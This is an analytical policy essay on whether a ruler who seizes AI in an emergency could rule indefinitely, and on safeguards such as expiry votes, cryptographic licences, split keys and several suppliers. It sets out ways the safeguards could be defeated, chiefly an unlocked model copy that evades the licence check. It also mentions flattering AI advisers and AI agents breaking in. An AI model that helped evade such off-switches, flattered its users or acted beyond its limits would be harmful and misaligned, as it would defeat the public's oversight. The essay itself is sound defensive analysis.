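
In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why totalitarian governments, which try to control almost every part of life, had been so short-lived. Hitler's fell because he lost a war. The Soviet Union and China changed after Stalin and Mao died, because later leaders would not keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Both governments had been secure while millions of people starved, so Caplan doubts that economic failure ended totalitarian rule. He thinks officials lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A government could shut out the rest of the world, but it would then fall behind.

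He thought such rule would last longer if technology solved the problem of succession, through brain scans, genetic screening or longer lives for rulers. He thought a world government would also prolong it, because there would be no freer country for comparison. He expected better surveillance to do little, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year had been enough to keep a nation afraid. He saw secret sceptics inside the party as the greater threat to such rule.

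In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could solve the succession problem. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. People pass on a ruler's aims imperfectly from one generation to the next. An AI system could instead preserve those aims in a mind that answers questions about new situations, with copies of that mind kept in many places. If each copy had a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted, independently of the others, the chance that a majority of three copies would be corrupted is about 3 in 10,000. With seven copies, it is about one in three million.

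Even with perfect storage, an AI system's aims can change as it learns. To prevent this, Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting systems to an earlier, tested state, having less experienced copies check the more experienced ones, and deciding hard questions by majority vote. The government could also forbid any line of thought that kept making copies doubt the original aims, or even halt all progress in philosophy and technology.

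Loyal AI could also watch everyone. By one estimate, renting computing power that roughly matched a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, so assigning an AI guard to every person would have cost nearly $90,000 a year for each guard. Computing prices have fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. If that continued, the annual cost per guard would be between $300 and $15,000 in 2032, although current chip designs are approaching physical limits.

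*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a simpler version, in which a regime takes a snapshot of a loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. The paper also explains how one country could outgrow all its rivals. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country with a fixed head start stays the same number of times larger than its rival. If AI made growth itself accelerate, that ratio would rise. In the paper's example, an economy's size after *t* periods is e^(*t*²), and one country is a period ahead. It is about 20 times as large as its rival when the rival is at *t* = 1, and about 150 times as large when the rival is at *t* = 2.

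| Part of the argument | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| AI preserves the ruler's aims | Developers can make AI reliably loyal and can detect any change in its aims |
| Machines solve succession | The ruler wants his aims to outlive him, and nobody with access alters them later |
| No outside competitor remains | One state or alliance dominates the world's economy and armed forces |

Finnveden and colleagues are confident about storage and defence but less so about loyalty. They claim only that such rule is feasible, and say little about how likely it is. Their longest estimate, of millions of years or more, applies to an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up, which is very different from a president who has seized some data centres. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, likewise describes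 serious obstacles to dominating much of the world and then eliminating competition, resistance and social change.

### Elections and courts

Voters could end emergency rule in India and Hungary because officials and police then worked for the winners. Machines would accept an election result or a court ruling only if they followed the law and not the ruler. If they followed the law, a system that could prevent any revolution might still let people change it by voting, as Finnveden and colleagues point out.

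In Chile, an election result took effect partly because a few commanders insisted on it. General Augusto Pinochet, who had seized power in 1973, held a referendum in October 1988 on whether he should rule for another eight years, and won only about 44 percent of the vote. That night, before the government had admitted defeat, the head of the air force, Fernando Matthei, told reporters that Pinochet had lost. Pinochet asked the other commanders for emergency powers, and they refused. He needed their agreement because each of them led a separate force, and he might not have asked if he had controlled a single automated force himself.

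### Splits among the few in control

Pinochet's commanders were part of his government. In *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986), Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter argued that every transition from authoritarian rule begins with a division inside the regime between hard-liners, who want to continue as before, and others, who think the government will eventually have to hold elections.

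Such divisions could still occur under automation, because a ruler would still share access to the machines with somebody. Automation might even make coups easier. Suppose five people hold the codes to an automated army, and any three of them can command it. Three could overthrow the other two in minutes, without having to persuade any troops. If all five had to agree, no group could use the army against the others, but any one of them could stop it from acting.

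But after a coup like this, the same machines would have a new commander. In earlier governments, a losing faction could seek public support, because crowds and strikes might tip the balance. Yeltsin, for example, had tens of thousands of people around the parliament building in Moscow. A crowd would be of little use to either faction when control of the machines depends on who holds the codes. Splits would therefore remain dangerous for the ruler but become less likely to lead to freer government.

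### Economic dependence on the population

A ruler who needs people's work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and at least partly willing. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that if AI could do most jobs, governments and companies would earn their income from AI and lose much of their incentive to invest in people.

Drago and Laine named the idea after the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed, partly because their governments depend less on citizens' taxes. If the comparison is sound, we can check the argument against the history of oil states.

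Researchers disagree about how far oil keeps autocrats in power. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), by Michael Ross, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. But these countries also differed in many other ways. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, followed countries over long periods and found that they did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources.

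In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when governments of developing countries took over oil income that foreign companies had kept. Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes found in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015) that oil income helped autocracies survive mainly by protecting them from rival autocrats. Oil income did not clearly make a transition to democracy less likely.

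So income that does not depend on citizens probably helps autocrats who can get it, but the effect is moderate. What the country is like when the money arrives also matters. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. A government that first collected large AI revenues during an emergency would do so while the usual checks on it were weak.

Oil states still need workers. In the autumn of 1978, striking Iranian oil workers cut production from about six million barrels a day to less than two million, and the shah left the country in January. A fully automated economy would have no workers to strike, so the evidence from oil states probably understates how much full automation would help a ruler. That evidence is a better guide to the earlier stages, when machines have replaced the police but people still grow food, pay taxes and maintain power stations.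 Emergency rule that began in 2026 would be at that stage, and a long strike could still seriously weaken it.

### Foreign rivals

Foreign armies have ended some of the worst dictatorships. In 1979 Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia, and Tanzania drove out Idi Amin in Uganda. But Svolik's figures show that this is rare, and a country with nuclear weapons or a large automated army would be especially hard to invade.

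Caplan had in mind a less violent pressure, comparison with other countries. Boris Yeltsin later wrote that the full shelves of a Houston supermarket he visited in 1989 made him despair for the Soviet people. An AI system that engineers regularly reset would not keep any doubts raised by such a comparison. The people who command it could still have them, so the comparison would lose its effect only once no human could change the system's aims.

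A richer neighbour does not guarantee change, even under human rulers. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, although South Korea is now far richer. Caplan predicts that isolated dictatorships will eventually fall so far behind that others can remove them at little risk, but North Korea has used part of its limited wealth to build nuclear weapons. Rivals might also become dictatorships. Caplan takes from George Orwell's novel *1984* the idea of a world divided among a few totalitarian states, where officials who looked abroad would see nothing better.

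*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the leading country or company could use a temporary advantage to secure chips, minerals and energy sites before others realised their value. Caplan thinks it highly implausible that whoever made a breakthrough first could keep it to themselves long enough to dominate the world. Events so far support him, since the American military has agreements with eight leading AI companies and half of the models PowerBench tested were Chinese. A lead of a few months would matter much more if growth accelerated as in the paper's example, but no economy has yet grown like that.

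Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He lowered the estimate to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 percent if only one country remained. He admits that these numbers involve guesswork. They predate modern AI, but they show that his fear depends mainly on rival countries disappearing, which would not happen just because one government automated its police.

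### The ruler's death

Dictatorships usually survive the death of the dictator. *When Dictators Die* (Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, 2016) examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014. The regime continued in 92 percent of cases.

An unexpected death may have more effect. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared successful assassinations with failed attempts, since luck often decides which attempts succeed. A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt.

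This evidence is consistent with Caplan's account of Stalin and Mao, because a leader's death can greatly improve life under a regime without ending it. The Communist parties stayed in power after both men died, but Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin had and released most of the slave labourers.

Longer lives might help rulers less than Caplan feared. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Presumably most would lose power in some other way. But the average would be a poor guide to how long someone as secure as Stalin would rule.

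AI would make more difference to what happens after a ruler dies. Naming an heir gives that person a reason to want the ruler dead, but he risks a struggle after his death if he names nobody. With obedient machines, he could keep his choice secret until he died, or have no heir and leave the machines instructions to follow indefinitely. Those instructions would last only if nobody could change them, and the engineers who maintained the machines would have the access and a strong motive to do so.

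### Mistakes and bad information

Many autocrats have lost power through their own mistakes. In *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), Daniel Treisman studied transitions to democracy since 1800 and concluded that in about two-thirds of them, rulers had been trying to keep power but made errors that weakened their hold on it. They lost elections they had called or wars they had started, ignored unrest until it was too late, or began small reforms that they could not control. Argentina's generals, for example, invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 because they did not expect Britain to fight for the islands. They lost the war and held elections the following year.

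Fear causes some of these errors. Caplan points out that reporting a coming disaster in a totalitarian state can look like disloyalty, so officials keep quiet. The threat of prison would not keep an AI adviser from reporting bad news. If one had correctly forecast Pinochet's defeat in the Chilean referendum, he might have found an excuse to cancel it. Better information could therefore remove one of the most common ways authoritarian rule ends.

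However, developers can train AI to please its users, sometimes without meaning to. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it made the chatbot too flattering. A ruler who retrained his AI advisers whenever they disagreed with him would soon hear only agreement. Accurate advice also helps only if the ruler believes it. Stalin received many warnings that Germany was about to invade in 1941 and ignored them. Automation would probably prevent some mistakes, but a ruler with nobody to restrain him could also make larger ones.

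### When the machines fail

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. An automated police force that ran on one model could fail in the same way. The calculation about corrupted copies assumed that each copy fails independently, but a bad update or a successful hack could affect all of them at once. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about whether a dominant government could resist attack.

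A technical failure would give the ruler's opponents an opportunity, but they would have to use it quickly. If the machines stopped for three days, an organised opposition might take over the ministries and data centres, but scattered individuals who had spent ten years under surveillance would probably still be working out whom to trust when the machines restarted.

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Veitch (2025) expects AI to make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states control people through threats and appeals to loyalty, and neither works on AI agents. A government cannot frighten or imprison an agent, which may copy itself or move to another country, and any loyalty the agent shows is simulated. AI would also anger many citizens by putting people out of work in states whose claim to rule depends on economic growth.

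Veitch is right that punishment would not work, but a ruler has little need to punish a system that he can delete or reset. Simulated loyalty is also enough for him if the system reliably does what he wants. Veitch's objection is stronger when the ruler cannot predict or contain his systems, and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 show that this is a real problem. Angry citizens would threaten the ruler only if they could still do something he could not ignore, and they could not strike if machines had already taken their jobs.

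Veitch also doubts that democracies or courts can control autonomous AI. If Veitch is right, a ruler's loss of control over his machines would not return power to the public.

### Years, a lifetime or indefinitely

Whether these ways of ending the rule are good enough depends on how long the rule has to last. If its chance of ending is the same every year, we can calculate how small that chance must be for the rule to have a 50% chance of lasting that long.

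| How long the rule must last | Yearly chance of ending that gives it even odds |
|---|---|
| 5 years | About 13% |
| 35 years, roughly the rest of a ruler's life | About 2% |
| 1,000 years | About 0.07% |

The arguments strongly support the possibility of automated emergency rule lasting for years. Rulers have often held power that long with human staff, and automation would make strikes, uprisings and mutinies less dangerous to them. Lifelong rule is also plausible, since Stalin and Mao achieved it without AI. To rule for life, a ruler would need to have secure control of the machines and survive his own colleagues, who have been the greatest danger to autocrats.

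Indefinite rule requires far more. Besides policing, machines would have to run the economy and repair themselves. They would have to keep obeying after the people who built them were gone, and no foreign rival could remain strong enough to interfere. Seizing AI in an emergency would not achieve any of this by itself, but it might give a ruler time to work on it.

*What is lock-in*, a comparison of definitions, includes one under which something is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. Under that definition, automated emergency rule could be locked in even if a revolution remained possible but extremely unlikely.

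The yearly chance of the rule ending also does not have to be tiny from the start. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a government could first make itself stable for a few decades and then use that time to become more stable still. Suppose the chance is 2 percent a year in the first decade and halves every decade after that. The rule then has about a 67 percent chance of never ending. If the chance stayed at 2 percent, the rule would almost certainly end within a few centuries.

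This is the best argument for the strong claim, but it requires every way the rule could end, including through accidents, to keep becoming less likely. If coups and technical failures together kept the yearly chance from falling below 0.1 percent, the rule would eventually end, though it might take a thousand years. In the example where the chance keeps halving, about half of the total danger to the ruler comes in the first ten years, when he is most likely to still need people and have foreign rivals.

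## Safeguards that could keep emergency control reversible

Someone who seizes control of AI in an emergency is weakest at the beginning, while people still run the power stations and parliament can still meet. Safeguards therefore have to work during that period and against the person who holds the emergency powers. A fair test of a proposal is whether it still works after someone who wants to keep power declares an emergency.

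Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections it recommends, but gives reasons to build them anyway. A leader cannot remove some of them without another party's consent. Removing others is harder to justify if they impose little burden. Many people might take power if given an easy opportunity but would not work for years to get it, so removing that opportunity could prevent most attempts. This last reason fits emergencies well, because a government might take over AI systems for honest reasons and only later notice what it could do with them.

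### Expiry dates and renewal votes

Rozenshtein suggests that Congress limit emergency declarations to 30 or 60 days unless they are renewed. An American emergency now lapses after a year, but the president can renew it alone. Congress can end one earlier only by a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end Trump's emergency over the Mexican border, but he vetoed both resolutions and Congress failed to override him. In effect, a president needs the support of only 34 of the 100 senators to keep an emergency going. If Congress had to approve each renewal, the president would need a majority in both chambers every month or two.

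But a president could also veto the bill introducing this limit, and Rozenshtein finds a veto-proof majority very hard to imagine. He adds that presidents control how officials carry out laws, so a president could interpret the limit narrowly or ignore it.

Even where parliaments must vote on emergency powers, they often renew them. A reliable worldwide figure for how often such votes fail is hard to find, and the best-known emergencies are probably those that dragged on. Turkey's parliament renewed its state of emergency seven times, for three months each time. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French parliament renewed its state of emergency six times. The French emergency ended in 2017, just after a new law moved several of the powers into ordinary law.

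El Salvador comes closest to Rozenshtein's limit, since its emergencies last 30 days at a time. Its parliament declared one in March 2022 after a wave of gang murders. By the summer of 2025 it had renewed the emergency about forty times, and police and soldiers had arrested more than 80,000 people. Canada's government gave up its emergency powers in February 2022 after nine days, while the Senate was still debating whether to confirm them. The police had already cleared the protesters, so the debate may have had little effect on the decision.

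A renewal vote restrains a ruler only if the ruler might lose it. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a vote every couple of months, with the required majority rising from a simple majority to 60, 70 and finally 80 percent. Orbán's coalition held about 68 percent of the seats in Hungary, so he would have needed votes from outside it by the third renewal. But the party of El Salvador's president won 54 of 60 seats in 2024, enough to meet even the 80 percent threshold.

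A ruler can also avoid a strict limit by using a different law. South Africa's constitution requires a 60 percent vote in parliament to keep extending a state of emergency. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it one month at a time without a vote. The extensions continued for two years. An expiry rule for AI would have to cover every legal power that could allow the same use of the same machines.

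### An off switch outside the government

An expiry date in law also needs someone to act on it, since a machine will keep working after a vote fails unless something stops it. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that fully autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, be required to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. The courts or a legal review panel could hold an "off switch", or developers could train the systems to seek out and respond to legitimate oversight, or both. This training is a form of law-following AI, and it lasts only until the ruler retrains the system. How long an off switch lasts depends on how it works.

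Military police in Hawaii stopped Judge Metzger's papers from being delivered. A ruler could similarly block a court's shutdown signal or have engineers remove the receiver. A system that stops by itself unless it gets fresh permission is harder to defeat. Researchers have proposed this for AI chips, mainly to enforce export controls. A chip would need a new digital licence periodically and would stop working properly without one.

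An enforcement system could run on a 30-day licence in the same way. The ruler would need the court to renew the licence to keep the system running, whereas he could defeat a shutdown command just by blocking the court's message.

A single judge who issued the licences would be easy to threaten or replace. On its first day in May 2021, El Salvador's new parliament dismissed all five judges of the country's constitutional chamber. Cryptography can split a key among several people so that, for example, any three of five can issue a licence together. Suppose each of the five has a 30 percent chance of giving in to an improper demand and a 90 percent chance of being available and willing to approve a proper renewal.

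| Key holders who must agree | Chance that an improper renewal succeeds | Chance that a proper renewal fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 1% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 41% |

These figures assume that the holders decide independently. If one vote could replace all five, the ruler would need to win only that vote, so different institutions should appoint the holders.

The licence would be useless if the ruler could run the same model without it, on ordinary chips and from an unprotected copy of the weights. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of each model just after training and storing it in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the weights, so if anyone changes the weights, they no longer match the stored code. If inspectors could check the machines in use, the fingerprint could reveal that someone had retrained a model to obey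 the ruler, but it could not stop anyone from using the retrained model.

### Posts that only people may hold

Rozenshtein also suggests that the law require a human in the loop for critical decisions, which would preserve some posts that people must fill. He concedes that the human might approve decisions without scrutinizing them.

Good evidence supports this objection. In an experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. An official who reviews hundreds of lawful orders for each unlawful one has a similar task. Judges also approve nearly everything in some settings. Between 1979 and 2012, the secret court that authorises American intelligence wiretaps rejected 11 of about 33,900 requests.

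However, a check with a high approval rate can still be useful. In 2013 the wiretap court's chief judge told Congress that about a quarter of recent applications had changed substantially because of the court's questions. The government also presumably holds back requests it expects to lose. Managers can keep reviewers alert by limiting their caseload and adding test cases, as airports do when they show baggage screeners fake images of weapons. But managers would have no reason to do this under a ruler who wants routine approval.

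An official who is bored by routine approvals still holds the post and can notice an unusual request. Clearing flights over Seoul was presumably routine for Colonel Kim Moon-sang on most nights, yet he noticed when nobody would tell him what the helicopters were for. Routine consent is more dangerous in a slow emergency because no single night stands out.

A law that requires humans to carry out arrests does far more to restrain a ruler than one that only requires humans to approve them, because arrests take many more people. At 20 seconds per detention order, three full-time officials could approve a million orders in a year. Even careful review, at ten minutes per order, would take only about 83 officials, and a ruler could probably find that many loyal people. If each arrest took three officers four hours, a million arrests in a year would take about 6,000 officers.

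A ruler could waive either rule on the first day of an emergency. But waiving the second would gain him little at first if the police had never bought machines that could make arrests.

### Armed machines at home

Amodei would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by the police. He accepts that a country may need them against a foreign enemy, as Ukraine might against Russia, but sees no justification for using them against Americans.

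By itself, a ban on use is easy to suspend in an emergency, and drones meant for a foreign war would work just as well at home. A ban on police ownership would have more lasting effects, because a force that had never owned such weapons would have no stock of them and no staff trained to maintain them, and would still employ officers who could refuse orders. The army's weapons would remain a danger, so the off switch matters most for them. Forethought also recommends that no one person be able to command enough military AI for a coup. Orders could pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, possibly with a veto for judges.

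Amodei's ban would also leave a large gap because it covers only fully autonomous weapons. If one officer approved each shot for fifty drones, the government could argue that the ban did not apply.

An international treaty would be harder for one ruler to repeal, but none exists yet. On 21 November 2026, members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and gave a group of experts two years to draft a text on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they put off deciding whether it would be binding. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so the United States and Russia were able to block formal treaty negotiations, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States wants voluntary rules, and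 Russia considers the existing laws of war sufficient.

The resulting text will probably not cover a government that uses such weapons against protesters. Chengeta, in *Is the Convention on Conventional Weapons the appropriate framework*, notes that the convention applies only to armed conflict, and that one of its protocols expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Rules like these could cover drones in a civil war but not the same drones above a demonstration. At talks in 2021, India and Israel objected to any mention of human rights law, although Christof Heyns had warned in the 2013 UN report that prompted the talks that states could use these weapons to "suppress domestic enemies".

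The experts' definition is narrow in other ways too. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the version they agreed in September, which covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator intervening. This would exclude a robot that could only chase people or catch them in a net, and arguably also a system whose operator approved each target after 20 seconds.

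GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, called on states to keep lethal autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command and to ensure that someone could deactivate them in time or that they could deactivate themselves. The draft did not require that anyone outside that chain be able to deactivate them, so it would give little protection against a head of state at the top of the chain.

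Human rights law does apply in peacetime, as Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) stresses. The organisation expects police forces to use autonomous weapons. Under the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, governments can suspend the right to peaceful assembly in an emergency but not the right to life. The UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote, would be a better place to negotiate rules for peacetime. At least two dozen states outside the convention attended its May 2025 meeting on autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Countries that wanted to keep the weapons could still refuse to join a treaty.

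### Several suppliers and equal access

Forethought recommends that armies develop their AI systems with models from several independent companies. Systems from different companies could monitor one another, and a secret loyalty or security flaw in one would be less likely to affect them all.

Whether having several suppliers also protects against unlawful orders depends on how the government uses them. Suppose it has models from four companies, and each model independently has a 50 percent chance of refusing an unlawful order. If the ruler needs only one model to obey, he succeeds 94 percent of the time. If he needs all four, he succeeds 6 percent of the time. With a single supplier he would succeed 50 percent of the time, so four suppliers are worse than one when any of them can carry out the order alone.

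The Pentagon's move away from Anthropic in 2026 shows that a government can treat suppliers as interchangeable, although the change took months. Requiring all four models to agree would also block about one lawful order in five if each model independently accepted 95 percent of such orders.

Amodei also proposes that anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, should have access to AI at least as capable as what the government is allowed to use in that case. He suggests deriving this from existing rights, such as the right to a lawyer. A government that wanted to use its best model against a defendant would then have to give the defendant access to one at least as good. But better legal advice would do little for someone held without a hearing.

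Access may matter more to a legislature about to vote on renewal. Its members must judge whether the danger has passed, often from evidence the government controls. Rozenshtein would restore the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995, and create an inspector general for AI with clearance to examine secret systems. He concedes that agencies might capture the inspector, and that members of Congress who understood the systems might still defer to the president.

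Forethought proposes sharing AI planning and strategy capabilities with the public where possible. Where that is too dangerous, it would give access to auditors, representatives of all political parties and others. An emergency order could quickly cut off legislators' access to a model on a company's servers. A model they already ran on their own computers would be harder to take away, though it would gradually fall behind the government's.

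### The cost to a government acting in good faith

All these safeguards would also hinder a government trying to stop a real attack. Like friction among officials, they might cause delays that do more harm than the abuse they were meant to prevent.

One safeguard is to require consent when emergency powers are renewed instead of when they begin. The president could act alone at first, but would need the consent of parliament and the key holders to continue after 30 days. Another is to make it easier to stop an AI system than to use it against people. A single official might be allowed to shut down a dangerous data centre, but several people would have to consent before its AI could be used to search messages or detain suspects.

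Amodei's proposal for regulating AI companies fits this second reply. Independent testers would examine powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism. This power to keep a model out of use would exist in ordinary law. Catching dangerous models earlier might also prevent some emergencies.

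Neither reply removes the problem. If attackers were still inside the power grid on day 30, the government would need to keep its own AI defences running, and a legitimate renewal requiring four of five key holders would fail about one time in twelve. Defensive systems could have longer licences than systems that watch or detain people, but that would give a ruler a reason to describe surveillance as defence, as with the network monitoring in Rozenshtein's example.

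### A 30-day emergency, step by step

In a hypothetical country, the president's party holds 140 of parliament's 300 seats. After an AI attack on the country's banks, the president declares an emergency and uses AI for surveillance and policing. The law ends the emergency after 30 days unless parliament renews it by a majority of those voting. The AI systems run on a 30-day licence, which can be renewed only if parliament has voted to renew the emergency and three of five key holders approve. The attack ends within a week, but the president wants to stay in control.

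If everyone follows the rules, the president loses the vote by 160 to 140 and the machines stop on day 30. To continue, the president would need police officers and officials to do the machines' work, and they would know the emergency had legally ended. A president determined to avoid this has several options.

| How the president could defeat the safeguards | What would make it harder | What would remain possible |
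|---|---|---|
| Arrest 25 opposition members and win the vote by 140 to 135 | Require 151 votes, a majority of all seats | Bribing or threatening 11 members |
| Let the emergency lapse and declare another | Limit the total days per year under any emergency law | Moving the powers into ordinary law, given a majority |
| Put pressure on three key holders | Have different institutions appoint them | Threats against their families |
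| Run an unlocked copy of the AI | Build the licence check into the chips and inspect data centres | A hidden copy on older chips |

In 2020, Hungary's government returned to rule by decree within months of ending its first pandemic emergency. Moving emergency powers into ordinary law is less dangerous if elections remain fair, because a later parliament can repeal them.

The president needs only one of these methods to work. If each of the four had an independent 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 59 percent. Blocking one method completely would reduce this to 49 percent, while halving each method's chance would reduce it to 34 percent. A perfect voting rule would therefore help less than moderate improvements to every safeguard, including data centre inspections.

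The unlocked copy is probably the most serious weakness, because it needs the fewest people and the president can prepare it in secret. If the president starts only after the declaration, engineers have 30 days to remove the licence check or retrain a different model, and they can refuse or stall until the machines stop. If an unlocked copy already exists, the president doesn't need them for this work during the emergency. Inspectors would have to find the copy before the emergency began, while they could still get into the building.
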